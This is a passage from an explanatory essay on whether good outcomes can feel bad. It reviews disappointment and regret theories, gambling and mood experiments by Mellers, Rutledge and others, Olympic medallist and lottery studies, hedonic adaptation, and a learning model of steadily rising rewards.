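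Suppose the player turned down a guaranteed $8 to play the game. A payout of $6 is $2 less than the forgone $8, so the adjustment is 1 − 0.8^(−2) = −0.56. A payout of $10 gives an adjustment of +0.36. The adjustment can never add more than 1, but it can subtract any amount. If the player wins $10 and learns that the next table would have paid $20, the adjustment is −8.31 and the win is worth only 1.69. If the next table would have paid $21, the win is worth −0.64.

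Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, added a single number, β, to expected utility. In this theory, people compare each prize with the value of the gamble itself, which is usually a little below the average payout. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, show that this value is the point at which

average elation = (1 + β) × average disappointment

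With a β of 1, the game is worth 7.33, because $10 is 2.67 above that, twice as far as $6 is below it (1.33). Gul's original calculation reduces the utility of the better prize and leaves the utility of the disappointing one unchanged.

| Theory | Value of $6 | Value of $10 | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Bell's disappointment theory | 5 | 10.5 | 7.75 |
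| Regret theory, after turning down $8 | 5.44 | 10.36 | 7.90 |
| Gul's disappointment aversion, β = 1 | 6 | 8.67 | 7.33 |

Every value in the table is positive, but that depends on the weights. If shortfalls had a weight of four in Bell's theory, $6 would be worth 6 − 8 = −2.

Adding 100 to the utility of every prize doesn't change which games the player prefers, either in Gul's theory or under the learning rule, so we can't tell from the player's choices where the neutral point lies.

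The best-known evidence for these theories is a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory doesn't allow both preferences. Disappointment could explain them, since getting nothing is far more upsetting when a million dollars seemed almost certain. But theories without disappointment can explain them too. Also, the disappointing outcome is winning nothing, so we can learn little from the puzzle about how people react to a smaller prize.

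### Asking people how a win feels

*Decision Affect Theory* (Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues, 1997) measured the feelings directly. Students watched a pointer spin on a pie chart of a gamble's prizes and their odds. When it stopped, they rated their feelings from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated).

In the first experiment, 67 students played 50 gambles, each with one outcome of zero and another between a $56.70 loss and a $56.70 win. Surprise strengthened their reactions. They gave a $56.70 win an average rating of 36 when it had been almost certain and 46 when its probability was 9%. An unexpected $5.40 win even pleased them more than an expected $9.70 win.

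In the second experiment, 47 students played gambles in which most pairs of outcomes came from wins and losses of $8, $16 and $32. At even odds, students gave an $8 win an average rating of 26 when the alternative was losing $32, and 0 when the alternative was winning $32. They rated an $8 loss as slightly pleasant, at 3, when they could have lost $32.

The team summarised the results in a formula, which Mellers (2000), in *Choice and the Relative Pleasure of Consequences*, states in this form:

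feeling = J[utility of outcome + disappointment term × (1 − probability of outcome)]

J converts the feeling into a number on the rating scale. The disappointment term depends on the difference in utility between the prize the student won and the one they missed. The probability is the student's own estimate.

This is closely related to the illustrative formula in the first section, where valence is the reward plus a weighted prediction error. In a gamble with two outcomes, the prediction error is the outcome received minus the other outcome, times the probability of the other outcome. For a payout of $6 in the game above, that is (6 − 10) × 0.5 = −2. So if the disappointment term were proportional to the difference between the prizes, the two formulas would differ only in the rating scale.

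In the second experiment, students reacted to whether they had got the better or the worse outcome, and hardly at all to the size of the difference. The best-fitting formula added 29 for the better outcome and subtracted 41 for the worse one, before allowing for probability. If feelings worked like this everywhere, making all shortfalls smaller wouldn't make them less disappointing. But size did matter in the first experiment, when students got nothing. Mellers and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the missed outcome when they get nothing.

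With the fitted numbers, the formula gives about −2 for the $8 win when the student missed $32, close to the actual average of 0. It gives about −7 if the student had an 80% chance of the $32, and about +3 for a $16 win at even odds. A disappointing win therefore seems to be near the neutral point, and could be slightly below it if the larger prize had been likely.

The lowest average rating that the team cites for a win is 0, or neutral, for winning $8. Unless every student rated that win exactly 0, some must have rated it below neutral. But the scale ran from disappointment to elation, so it may have encouraged students to compare the win with the alternative instead of reporting how they felt overall. This is less of a worry because a later study by the same group found virtually identical results with a scale from "very very unhappy" to "very very happy".

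The stakes are a more serious problem because winning $8 on a single gamble didn't mean taking home another $8. The experimenters told the students they would earn $10 on average across two tasks and $15 at most, and paid everyone $12. The gambles also included many losses, so these ratings don't show how people would feel if they only ever won.

Because disappointment outweighed elation, surprises reduced pleasure on average. At even odds, the comparison adds 14.5 half the time and subtracts 20.5 the other half. The average loss is 3, which lowers the pleasure rating by about 2 points. An accurate learner's prediction errors average zero, but its feelings about them can still be negative on average.

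The gambles could still be worth playing. For a 50% chance of $8 and a 50% chance of $32, the formula gives ratings of about −2 and 34, which average 16. In a separate session, the students picked between pairs of gambles. Their choices had a correlation of 0.89 with which gamble had the better average feeling, and 0.20 with which gamble's worse outcome felt less bad. They seemed willing to risk disappointment for a better average. But choosing by utility alone would have led to mostly the same choices, so this is only modest evidence that they were weighing their feelings.

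### Feeling good and bad at once

A rating of 0 could come from someone who feels nothing, or from someone who feels equally good and bad.

Jeff Larsen, Peter McGraw, Barbara Mellers and John Cacioppo (2004) measured good and bad feelings separately in *The Agony of Victory and Thrill of Defeat*, the study of "disappointing wins" mentioned in the first section. They gave 20 students $5 each and had them play card games for real money. In the relevant games, a student won $5 when the other card showed $3, $6, $9 or $12, or lost $5 when the other card showed a loss of one of those amounts. The students then said whether they felt good and whether they felt bad, and rated each feeling they reported from 1 to 6.

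Participants felt less good and more bad about winning $5 when the prize they missed was larger. Compared with winning $5 instead of $3, disappointing wins were about 0.5 standard deviations less pleasant and about 0.8 more unpleasant. A shortfall seems to add displeasure as well as reduce pleasure.

The team also took the lower of each student's two ratings as a measure of mixed feelings. Someone who felt extremely good (6) and moderately bad (3) scored 3, and someone who felt only good scored 0. Twelve of the 20 students had more mixed feelings about disappointing wins and "relieving losses" (losses that could have been worse) than about plain wins and losses, and none showed the opposite pattern.

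Russell and Carroll argued in 1999 that people cannot feel happy and sad at the same moment, which would suggest that a disappointing win just feels dull. Daniel Kahneman had suggested in 1992 that such a win might produce good and bad feelings in rapid alternation. A student who alternated between them would report both when looking back on the whole experience.

To test this, the team asked another 20 students to hold down one button whenever they felt good, another whenever they felt bad, and both if they felt both. A computer checked the buttons every 200 milliseconds for nine seconds after the cards turned over. Students held both buttons for longer after disappointing wins and relieving losses than after plain ones. These overlaps lasted 3.3 seconds on average, and there were never more than three per game. If students had been alternating between the buttons and sometimes pressed both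 by accident, the overlaps should have been short and frequent.

This is good evidence against slow alternation, though the team accepts that feelings might alternate faster than people can move their fingers. Students might also have pressed both buttons because they thought a disappointing win ought to feel mixed. The team replies that the effects of comparison also show in the faces of Olympic medallists, whom nobody asked to describe their feelings. But the people who judged those faces gave a single rating of happiness, so those ratings can't show whether the medallists' feelings were mixed.

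In the first three seconds after the cards turned over, the missed prize made no clear difference to how long students pressed either button. In the next three seconds, they pressed the "bad" button for longer if they could have won more. Dopamine neurons respond to a missing reward in a fraction of a second, so the brain might register a shortfall well before the person feels bad about it. But the delay could also come from the time students needed to read and compare two cards and decide which buttons to press.

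If feelings can be mixed, a disappointing win can be good overall and still be partly unpleasant. A creature whose wellbeing never fell below neutral could still feel disappointment, unless its brain responded differently from ours to outcomes that were worse than expected.

### Silver medals and better jobs

In 1995 Victoria Medvec, Scott Madey and Thomas Gilovich reported that bronze medallists at the 1992 Summer Olympics looked happier than silver medallists. They argued that athletes compare their result with the most obvious alternative, which is gold for a silver medallist and fourth place with no medal for a bronze medallist. Athletes' expectations, as measured by a magazine's predictions, made no significant difference.

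McGraw, Mellers and Tetlock (2005), in *Expectations and emotions of Olympic athletes*, thought that silver medallists might look less happy because they had expected more. They showed silent television clips from the 2000 Olympics to 26 students who had no interest in sport, and asked them to rate each athlete from 1 ("agony") to 10 ("ecstasy"). This time the bronze medallists didn't look happier:

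| Result | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gold | 7.9 |
| Silver | 6.6 |
| Bronze | 6.3 |
| No medal | 4.3 |

Athletes who did better than the magazine *Sports Illustrated* had predicted looked happier than others with the same result. Bronze medallists it hadn't expected to win a medal looked happier than silver medallists it had expected to win gold. But the result explained about 23% of the variation in happiness ratings, while the difference from the prediction explained only 5%.

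McGraw and colleagues suggest that the earlier study missed this effect because its magazine predictions were poor. The correlation between predicted and actual results among silver and bronze medallists was only 0.25 in 1992, compared with 0.47 in 2000. McGraw and colleagues also left out athletes whose medal depended on a final match, such as silver medallists in boxing, who have just lost, and bronze medallists in some other sports, who have just won. Removing such athletes from the 1992 data shrank the gap between silver and bronze but didn't eliminate it.

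The newer study doesn't rule out the original explanation. Two bronze medallists whom the magazine had expected to win silver looked happier than those it had expected less of, as they might if they were relieved just to have a medal. The clips taken just after events showed only 14 silver and 10 bronze medallists, so a few cheerful athletes could change the result.

Silver medallists averaged 6.6, above the scale's midpoint of 5.5, so on average they seemed less happy than they could have been, but not unhappy. Expectations affect students' feelings about their grades in the same way. In a study cited by McGraw and colleagues, students who got a C after expecting a lower grade felt better than students who got a B after expecting a higher one.

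People can also do better and feel worse because of the way they choose. Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz reported in 2006 that some graduating students, known as maximisers, tended to look for the best possible job, while others would settle for a good enough one. The maximisers' starting salaries were about 20% higher, but they were less satisfied with their jobs and felt worse throughout the search.

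A maximiser who has looked at thirty jobs knows of more alternatives they might regret not taking than someone who took the third job they saw. But the students weren't randomly assigned a way of searching, and people who are harder to please may both search longer and enjoy the result less. Effort and uncertainty could also make people feel bad during the search. And someone can be less satisfied with a good job than another person is with a worse one, yet still be satisfied with it.

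### Regret and information about forgone outcomes

*On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) gives an example that separates regret from disappointment. A person chooses between two options, and one of five equally likely situations then determines what each pays.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | Situation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
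| Option A | $250 | $100 | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Option B | $0 | $250 | $100 | $100 | $50 |

Both options pay $100 on average. Someone who picks A and ends up in situation 2 gets exactly $100, so there is no prediction error, but they have reason for regret because B would have paid $250. Someone who picks B and ends up in situation 5 gets $50, which is less than expected, but they have no reason for regret because A would have paid the same.

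Regret and disappointment also seem to lead to different behavior. When Zeelenberg's team asked people to recall an intense experience of one or the other, those recalling regret were more inclined to correct their mistake, while those recalling disappointment felt more powerless and more inclined to do nothing. In a study of bad service, disappointed customers complained and regretful ones switched to another provider.

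Mellers found that regret is usually stronger than disappointment, perhaps because people feel responsible for their choices. But people can avoid much of it by not finding out what they missed. Suppose a player can take a certain $8 or play the game that pays $6 or $10. If the player will learn the game's result either way, both options are worth 7.90 under the regret formula. If the player learns the result only by playing, taking the $8 brings no regret and is worth 8, so the player should take it.

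In an experiment that Zeelenberg and colleagues describe, people chose between a safe and a risky gamble. Some knew they would learn the safe gamble's result whatever they chose, and they tended to choose that gamble. Others knew they would learn the risky gamble's result whatever they chose, and they tended to choose the risky one. Either way, they avoided finding out whether the other gamble would have been better.

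Avoiding this information can put a learner at a disadvantage. A player who sees the results of two games each round learns about both, while one who sees only the result of the game they chose has to play the other, possibly worse, game to learn about it.

However, learning from a forgone outcome doesn't require regret. Suppose a player expects 8 from each of two games, wins 10 from the first and learns that the second would have paid 20. The prediction errors are +2 and +12, so the player raises both expectations, the second by more, and has reason to try the second game next. The player can make both updates without the painful comparison, 10 − 20 = −10.

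Regret may still be how people learn from such information. Zeelenberg and Jane Beattie studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player refuses. All the participants were proposers and learned that their offer had been accepted. They had made money, but some found out that they could have offered 10 guilders less and others only 2 guilders less. Those who had overpaid by 10 guilders felt more regret and made lower offers in the next round. When the researchers statistically controlled for regret, the difference in offers disappeared.

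This result doesn't show that regret caused the lower offers, because the proposers who had overpaid by 10 guilders had also learned more about how little they could get away with offering. Even someone who felt nothing would have lowered their offer after learning this. Since regret rose with the size of the mistake, controlling for regret also removed much of the difference in what the two groups had learned.

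A better experiment would change the regret and keep the information the same. Zeelenberg and colleagues found that people attribute less regret to someone whose bad outcome came from a random procedure than to someone whose own choice led to it. Experimenters could let a computer pick some proposers' first offers at random and tell every proposer how much less the other player would have accepted. If the proposers with random offers felt less regret but lowered their next offers just as much as the others, regret wouldn't be necessary for this kind of learning.

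## Studies that track people's mood from moment to moment

To find out how long disappointment over a small win lasts and how such reactions add up, researchers ask people to make a long series of choices and rate their happiness every few trials. They then fit an equation that predicts each rating from recent trials. They use the equation to estimate how much a person's mood depends on the rewards themselves and how much on the gap between rewards and expectations.

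### An equation for happiness

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014), 26 people each made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they rated their current happiness by moving a cursor along a line from "very unhappy" (scored as 0) to "very happy" (scored as 100).

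The volunteers started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they weren't happier at the end. Their average happiness rating went from 60 to 54, a difference that could easily be chance. In between, each rating typically differed from the previous one by about 17 points.

The team predicted these movements with an equation:

happiness = baseline + a × certain rewards + b × expected values + c × prediction errors

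The expected value is the average payout of a gamble the person chose, and the prediction error is the actual payout minus that average. Each term is a running total in which an event keeps only a fraction of its influence with each new trial. This fraction, the forgetting factor, averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had only 8% of the effect of a pound just won. All three weights were positive on average, and the equation explained about 47% of the variation in a person's ratings.

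In the team's account, happiness depends on whether things are going better than expected, not on how well they are going. One piece of evidence is that getting £0 lowered happiness when the alternative was winning £2 and raised it when the alternative was losing £2. The results also held in a later experiment in which 22 people, half of them from the original group, could see their total earnings on the screen throughout. This makes it less likely that people were just reporting how much they thought they had made.

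The team then put a shorter version of the game in a smartphone app, where 18,420 unpaid players gave more than 200,000 ratings. The equation's weights were positive in all 92 groups of 200 players. A preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues in 2021, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, mostly confirmed the original results.

Expectations affect happiness twice in this equation. Choosing a promising gamble made people happier straight away, even in a version of the game that sometimes hid the outcome. But a higher expectation also makes any outcome more disappointing, and this effect was larger. Lowering people's expectations should therefore make outcomes more pleasant and the wait for them less pleasant. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that announces a 50% chance of a six-hour delay and then a one-hour delay. By their equation,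 the average passenger should end up happier than if the airline had said nothing, though they note that the warning might have other drawbacks for the airline.

### When a win would lower happiness

The equation contains the same two quantities as the illustrative formula in the first section, so we can use it to estimate when a win would be disappointing enough to lower someone's mood. Daswani and Leike list weights from the laboratory data of 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors, in standard deviations of a person's ratings. We will assume these weights apply per pound.

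| Gamble | Expected value | Worse outcome | Effect of expected value | Effect of error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 or £2 | £1 | £0 | +0.35 | −0.80 | −0.45 |
| 20p or £1 | 60p | 20p | +0.21 | −0.32 | −0.11 |
| 60p or £1 | 80p | 60p | +0.28 | −0.16 | +0.12 |

Someone who wins 60p when they might have won £1 becomes less happy when they see the result, because the prediction error lowers their happiness by 0.16. But they are still happier than if they had never played. By this estimate, a payout pushes people below their baseline only if it is less than about 56% of what they expected.

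This is an extrapolation, because none of the gambles in the experiment had two winning outcomes. Each offered a win or nothing, a win or a loss, or a loss or nothing. The baseline also need not be neutral. It is the level of happiness that the equation predicts before anything happens in the game, so if people start out fairly happy, a total of −0.11 could leave them fairly happy.

### Rewards or surprises?

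Daswani and Leike used the smartphone data to test their definition of happiness, which consists only of prediction errors about present and future rewards. They assumed that players expected later trials to pay the average of their rewards so far. After dropping 762 players whose ratings never changed, they compared three models by correlating each model's predictions with each player's ratings.

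| Model | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Prediction errors only | 0.56 |
| Rutledge and colleagues' equation | 0.60 |
| Recent rewards only | 0.59 |

When they also assumed that players felt losses about 1.7 times as strongly as gains, the model with only prediction errors reached 0.60 too.

They called the comparison inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero. The average trial was worth 5.5 points, while players could win or lose up to 220 on a single trial. If a player expects 5.5 and wins 72, the prediction error is 66.5, which is close to the reward itself. A model based on rewards and one based on errors therefore make almost the same predictions.

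The data therefore can't show that happiness depends only on prediction errors, and rewards alone can't explain why £0 sometimes pleased people and sometimes didn't. A game in which people always won between 100 and 200 points would separate the models much better. The expected reward would be large, so the reward-only model would predict steadily high ratings, while the error-only model would predict ratings that rose at first and then fluctuated around the baseline.

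### Winning matters more than the prize

Most gambling games also don't require people to learn anything, because the odds are on the screen. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge gave 75 people a game that did. On each trial, they bet on one of two racing cars. They could see how many points each car would earn them if it won, but had to learn from experience which car won more often. In the stable version, one car won 80% of the races. In the volatile version, the better car changed every 20 races.

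The prizes varied at random, so their size gave no information about which car was better. This let the researchers compare two kinds of prediction error. If a player thinks the chosen car has an 80% chance of winning and it loses, the error about the probability is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, whatever the prize was. The error about the reward is −64 if the prize was 80 points and −8 if it was 10 points.

Players took the size of the prize into account when choosing a car, but their mood varied with their errors about probability. In the stable version, a model with probability errors explained 50% of the variation in ratings on average, against 38% for a model with reward errors. In the volatile version, the figures were 44% and 39%. Happiness after a win depended on how surprising the win was and hardly at all on the number of points.

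Blain and Rutledge conclude that mood reflects what people need to learn, but players may instead have cared more about winning than about the score. Everyone received £10 for taking part, and the points were worth nothing outside the game. However, the app's players weren't paid, and their mood still followed the points. It is also unclear how much the estimates of probability matter, because a model that used only whether each race was a win or a loss did almost as well in the stable version and slightly better in the volatile one.

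If mood were part of the learning process, it should change when learning does. Players learned much faster in the volatile version, with an average learning rate of 0.47 compared with 0.16 in the stable one, but their forgetting factors for mood barely differed (0.63 and 0.59). Players whose mood responded more strongly to errors didn't have higher learning rates either, although a sample of 75 could easily miss a weak relationship. This is some evidence that how much a shortfall bothers people is separate from how much they learn from it.

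### Shortfalls that leave mood alone

*The Effect of Reward Prediction Errors on Subjective Affect* (Forbes and Bennett, 2023) reports a weaker link between prediction errors and mood. In two online experiments, 300 people in total made risky choices and often rated their feelings. Beyond the effect of the reward's size, negative prediction errors affected people's feelings, but positive ones had no reliable effect. The negative errors mattered only when people had made the choice themselves and didn't learn what the other option would have paid.

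These results weaken the idea that mood responds to every prediction error. A learner needs positive errors as much as negative ones, and an unexpectedly low payout is just as informative when someone else picked the gamble. People seem able to get less than they expected without a measurable drop in mood, at least in a game with small stakes.

If only negative prediction errors affect mood, uncertainty will make people less happy on average than the rewards alone would, as it did for the students in Mellers's gambling experiments. Those students were disappointed by gambles they hadn't picked, so disappointment doesn't always require a choice. They rated their reaction to a single outcome, which may have brought out feelings that a general question about mood would miss.

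Bennett, with Guy Davidson and Yael Niv, has proposed a theory of mood that helps to explain why choice matters. In their Integrated Advantage model, mood is a fading total of how much better or worse a person's actions turned out than that person's typical behaviour would have. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, test a version of this comparison for games with two options:

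advantage = chosen outcome − (chosen outcome × probability of choosing it + other outcome × probability of choosing the other)

Suppose a player picks a game that pays $6 when another game pays $10. If the player picks the first game 90% of the time, the typical result is 0.9 × $6 + 0.1 × $10 = $6.40, and the advantage is $6 − $6.40 = −$0.40. If the player picks it only 10% of the time, the typical result is $9.60 and the advantage is −$3.60. The same $6 should therefore feel worse when the player rarely picks that game.

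When the experimenter makes the choice, the probability of choosing that option is effectively 1, so the advantage is zero and mood shouldn't change, which fits the results for forced choices. The theory may also explain why earlier expectations stopped mattering when people saw the other option's outcome, because they could then compare the two results directly. It doesn't obviously explain why only negative errors counted.

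If mood worked like this, a person could get less than expected without falling into a low mood. A player who always picks the same game never has a negative advantage, even though that game pays below its average half the time. But a player who tries both games will sometimes have a negative advantage, because the advantages of the two choices, weighted by how often the player makes them, add up to zero. In the example, 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 3.6 = 0. So this kind of bad mood would come from experimenting, which is also how people find out that the other game has improved.

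### The answer depends on the question

Parr and colleagues tested whether feelings follow the reward, the prediction error or the comparison with the option not taken. These are hard to separate because a larger reward improves all three. The team therefore estimated how ratings changed with the reward, the expected reward and the forgone reward, then found the mixture of the three theories that best reproduced the pattern. Under a pure prediction-error theory, for example, a dollar more of reward and a dollar less of expected reward have equal effects on ratings.

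In the first study, 101 people chose between pairs of images and saw what both would have paid, from a loss of $5 to a win of $5. From time to time they rated how they felt in general. In the second study, 191 people played a similar game for wins and losses of $2, and rated how the choice or its outcome made them feel. The table shows the share of the effects that each theory accounted for.

| Theory | How people felt in general | How the choice or outcome made them feel |
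|---|---|---|
| Reward | 18% | 71% |
| Prediction error | 50% | 4% |
| Forgone option | 24% | 9% |

All three theories explained some of the effects in both studies, and the comparison from the Integrated Advantage model contributed a little to each, but the balance between the theories changed completely. The team had expected that asking about a particular outcome would draw attention to the reward. The games also differed, so the wording may not be the only reason for the change. Either way, the two studies give very different estimates of how much weight people give to shortfalls.

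A third study, with 421 people, tested whether feelings influence later choices. Participants saw an amount between −$2 and +$2 in a box before choosing an image. They then had an equal chance of getting the amount in the box or the image's payout, which was a gain or loss of at most 5 cents. When the box had offered a lot, people felt worse about getting the image's payout. This disappointment had nothing to do with the image, but people were later more likely to choose images that had been paired with better feelings, as well as images that had paid more.

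This is evidence that feelings contribute to learning in people. It doesn't show that learning needs them, since the payouts also had a separate effect. In this game the feelings were unhelpful, because they led people to judge an image partly by what happened to be in the box.

### Exam grades, depression and anxiety

Students care more about their grades than about a few points in a game. Villano, Heller and colleagues reported in 2020 that how students' emotions changed over time was more strongly linked to the difference between the grade they got and the one they expected than to the grade itself. *Depression is associated with blunted affective responses to naturalistic reward prediction errors* (Villano and Heller, 2024) then studied 687 students as they learned their midterm grades. About a third of them qualified as depressed on a standard questionnaire.

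Students with more symptoms of depression got less of a lift when a grade was better than they had expected. They reacted no differently from other students to worse-than-expected grades or to the grade itself. If depression can dull the response to good surprises alone, the responses to good and bad surprises must be at least partly separate. It then seems possible in principle for someone to enjoy good surprises while hardly minding bad ones.

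In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a gambling task like Rutledge's and separated the symptoms specific to depression from those specific to anxiety. In pooled data from 1,026 people outside clinics, mood responded less to prediction errors in people with more depression-specific symptoms and more in people with more anxiety-specific symptoms. The general distress common to both conditions was associated with a lower baseline mood. Earlier studies had found that depressed people's moods responded normally to prediction errors. The team suggests this was because many depressed people are also anxious, so the two effects cancelled out.

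These relationships are weak. The correlation between anxiety-specific symptoms and sensitivity to errors was probably between 0.02 and 0.14. The equation also has a single weight for all prediction errors, so it can't show whether depression dulls disappointments, pleasant surprises or both. But people facing the same kinds of gambles differ in how much a shortfall affects them, much as the anxious and calmer mice did after their sugar was cut.

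### How low is a low rating?

Even a large drop in a happiness rating may not mean that someone feels bad. In the stable version of the car-racing game, players' average rating was 64 after a win and 34 after a loss. Players got no points for a loss, but they never had points taken away. A rating of 34 is well below the middle of a scale from "very unhappy" to "very happy", so we might conclude that merely failing to win made people unhappy.

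But Blain and Rutledge told players to treat the ends of the scale as extremes within the context of the experiment, so "very unhappy" meant roughly as unhappy as a car-racing game could make them. Someone having a pleasant afternoon could rate themselves at 34 after losing a race and still feel better than neutral. Blain and Rutledge also rescaled each person's ratings for most of their analyses, because people use such scales differently. This is sensible for studying what makes mood rise and fall, but it removes any information about each person's neutral point.

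One of the less successful models comes closer to supporting the claim about good outcomes. In this model, a prize raises happiness if it is above a reference point and lowers it if it is below. The reference point was estimated from the ratings at about 14 points in both versions of the game. The smallest prize was 10, so the model implies that winning it slightly lowered people's happiness. This is weak evidence because mood depended so little on the size of the prize, and it again concerns a fall in happiness, not a fall below neutral.

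Experimenters could locate the neutral point more accurately by giving people a game with no losses and asking after each disappointing win whether they would rather have skipped that round. If a player would rather have skipped a round in which they won 60p, that would suggest the round felt worse than neutral, which a rating of 34 can't show.

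## Adaptation to good conditions and the effect of steady improvement

A pay rise pleases most people for a while and then becomes normal. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, the drift of reported wellbeing back towards its earlier level after a lasting change in circumstances. A simple explanation is that the pay rise is at first better than the person expected, but their expectations adjust and the prediction error disappears. If that is right, good conditions stop producing pleasant surprises once people expect them, though steadily improving conditions might keep doing so.

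### How far people adapt

The best-known evidence is a 1978 study by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 people who had won large lottery prizes, 22 people from the same areas who hadn't, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Everyone rated from 0 to 5 their present happiness and their pleasure in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke.

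| Group | Present happiness | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| People who hadn't won | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The accident victims were nearly a point less happy than the comparison group, although the study is often cited as evidence that people adapt to almost anything. The winners weren't reliably happier than people who hadn't won, and they got less pleasure from everyday things such as breakfast, perhaps because the win had raised their standards.

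A study with 22 people in each group needs a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so this one could easily have missed a moderate benefit from winning. The researchers also had no ratings from before the win or the accident.

In a much larger study, published in 2020, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after their draws. They found that big winners were still more satisfied with their lives, with no sign that the effect was fading. The effect on reported happiness was smaller, so money may improve people's judgement of their lives more than their mood.

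A regular income can lose its effect faster. *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed income programs* (Karoub, 2024) describes a randomised trial that gave 1,000 adults $1,000 a month for three years. The improvements in stress and mental health lasted only about a year, although the money kept coming. This looks like adaptation, but the recipients knew the payments would end, and worry about losing them might also have reduced the benefit.

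Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, show that people adapt to some events more fully than others. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues used twenty rounds of a German survey and couldn't reject complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off, but men showed little sign of adapting to unemployment. *Back to Baseline in Britain* (2012) found the same broad pattern in eighteen rounds of a British survey.

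*Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, a review of large panel studies, is less optimistic. It associates divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment, and disability with lasting changes in wellbeing. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a study that fails to reject complete adaptation hasn't shown that adaptation was complete. People also differ a lot, so average wellbeing can return to its old level even if some people never recover.

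Newer evidence is inconclusive. *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* compares surveys in which people report bad events outside their control, such as bereavement or serious illness. In the data with one-year intervals, these events predicted lower life satisfaction among physically active people but not among inactive ones. In a different survey with two-year intervals, they did not predict a decline in either group. This is consistent with recovery within two years, but the surveys also differ in other ways.

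Part of the apparent adaptation may come from the way people use rating scales. In *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, Harrison (2025) addresses the puzzle that average life satisfaction in various countries hasn't risen with national income, although richer people are happier than poorer ones. The usual explanation is that expectations rise with wealth. Harrison considers the alternative that wellbeing has risen but people have stretched the scale. For example, someone who once rated a life with a secure job and a small flat 7 out of 10 might now have a much better life in mind as a 10, and so give the same 7 to a better life than before.

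### Adaptation as correct prediction

Daswani and Leike, who define happiness as the prediction error, explain adaptation as people learning to predict their rewards correctly again. A well-informed person's average happiness must then return to zero, whether they have won a lottery or lost the use of their legs. Daswani and Leike concede that this doesn't explain why people settle at different levels. They suggest that brain chemistry might shift the baseline, or that people might learn to call different levels "feeling happy."

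Incomplete adaptation fits the illustrative formula from the first section better than complete adaptation does. Suppose someone's conditions improve from 6 to 8 and the prediction error has a weight of 1. Valence jumps from 6 to 8 + 2 = 10, then settles at 8 as the surprise fades. The person has adapted, in that most of the thrill has gone, but is still better off than before. Complete adaptation to an event would suggest that the level itself has no effect on valence, but the lasting effect of unemployment suggests that some levels have a large one.

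Unemployment may also bring new shortfalls, since someone who applies for a job each week and hopes to get it can have a negative prediction error with each rejection. The panel results therefore don't prove that the level alone causes the harm.

Adaptation also doesn't take people back to neutral. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* notes that most people's usual level of wellbeing is positive and can change. A person could return from every pleasant surprise to a contented state, so adaptation alone is no reason to think an unvarying good life would feel bad.

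People don't always expect to adapt, however. *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events* (2015) compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with what they later reported, after marriage, widowhood, unemployment or disability. The forecasts were systematically wrong, at least partly because people didn't foresee adapting. Someone who marries expecting the early happiness to last could be disappointed by their own feelings even if the marriage is as good as they thought it would be.

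### Rewards that rise forever

Suppose that a reward rises by 1 every day, and a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 tracks only its current level. If the learner starts with an accurate expectation, its errors are +1, +1.9, +2.7 and so on. They level off at +10. At that point the learner raises its expectation by 0.1 × 10 = 1 each day, which only just keeps pace with the reward, so the gap stays the same. In general:

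steady error = daily rise / learning rate

A learner in this position is pleasantly surprised every day. It isn't disappointed when the growth stops, because its errors shrink towards zero (+9, +8.1, +7.3 and so on) without ever turning negative.

The gap also protects the learner from bad luck. Suppose that each day's reward can also be up to 4 above or below its trend. On the worst possible day, the reward is 4 too low. The expectation is a weighted average of past rewards, so past luck can have made it at most 4 too high. The error is still at least 10 − 8 = +2. No error is negative as long as

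2 × largest random deviation < daily rise / learning rate

Steady improvement is the clearest way for a learner to face uncertain rewards, keep learning from them, and never get less than it expects. The earlier limit on lifetime errors doesn't apply because the expectation can keep rising.

If rewards have a ceiling, the growth must end. Suppose a learner's reward starts at 50 and can't exceed 100, and random deviations are at most 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the reward has to rise by more than 0.4 a day to rule out negative errors, so the protection lasts less than 125 days. A learning rate of 0.01 would extend this to almost 1,250 days, but the learner would also be ten times slower to notice if its world got worse. At either rate, once the reward stops rising, the learner's prediction catches up and ordinary bad luck produces shortfalls again.

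Constant pleasant surprise also has a drawback, because the learner's estimate is always 10 too low. If a job now pays 60 and its pay is rising, the learner expects 50 from it and would leave it for a job that always pays 55.

### Learners that expect the improvement

A learner that is wrong in the same direction every day could easily do better. It could keep an estimate of how much the reward usually rises, and correct that estimate after each error too:

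new expected rise = old expected rise + trend rate × prediction error

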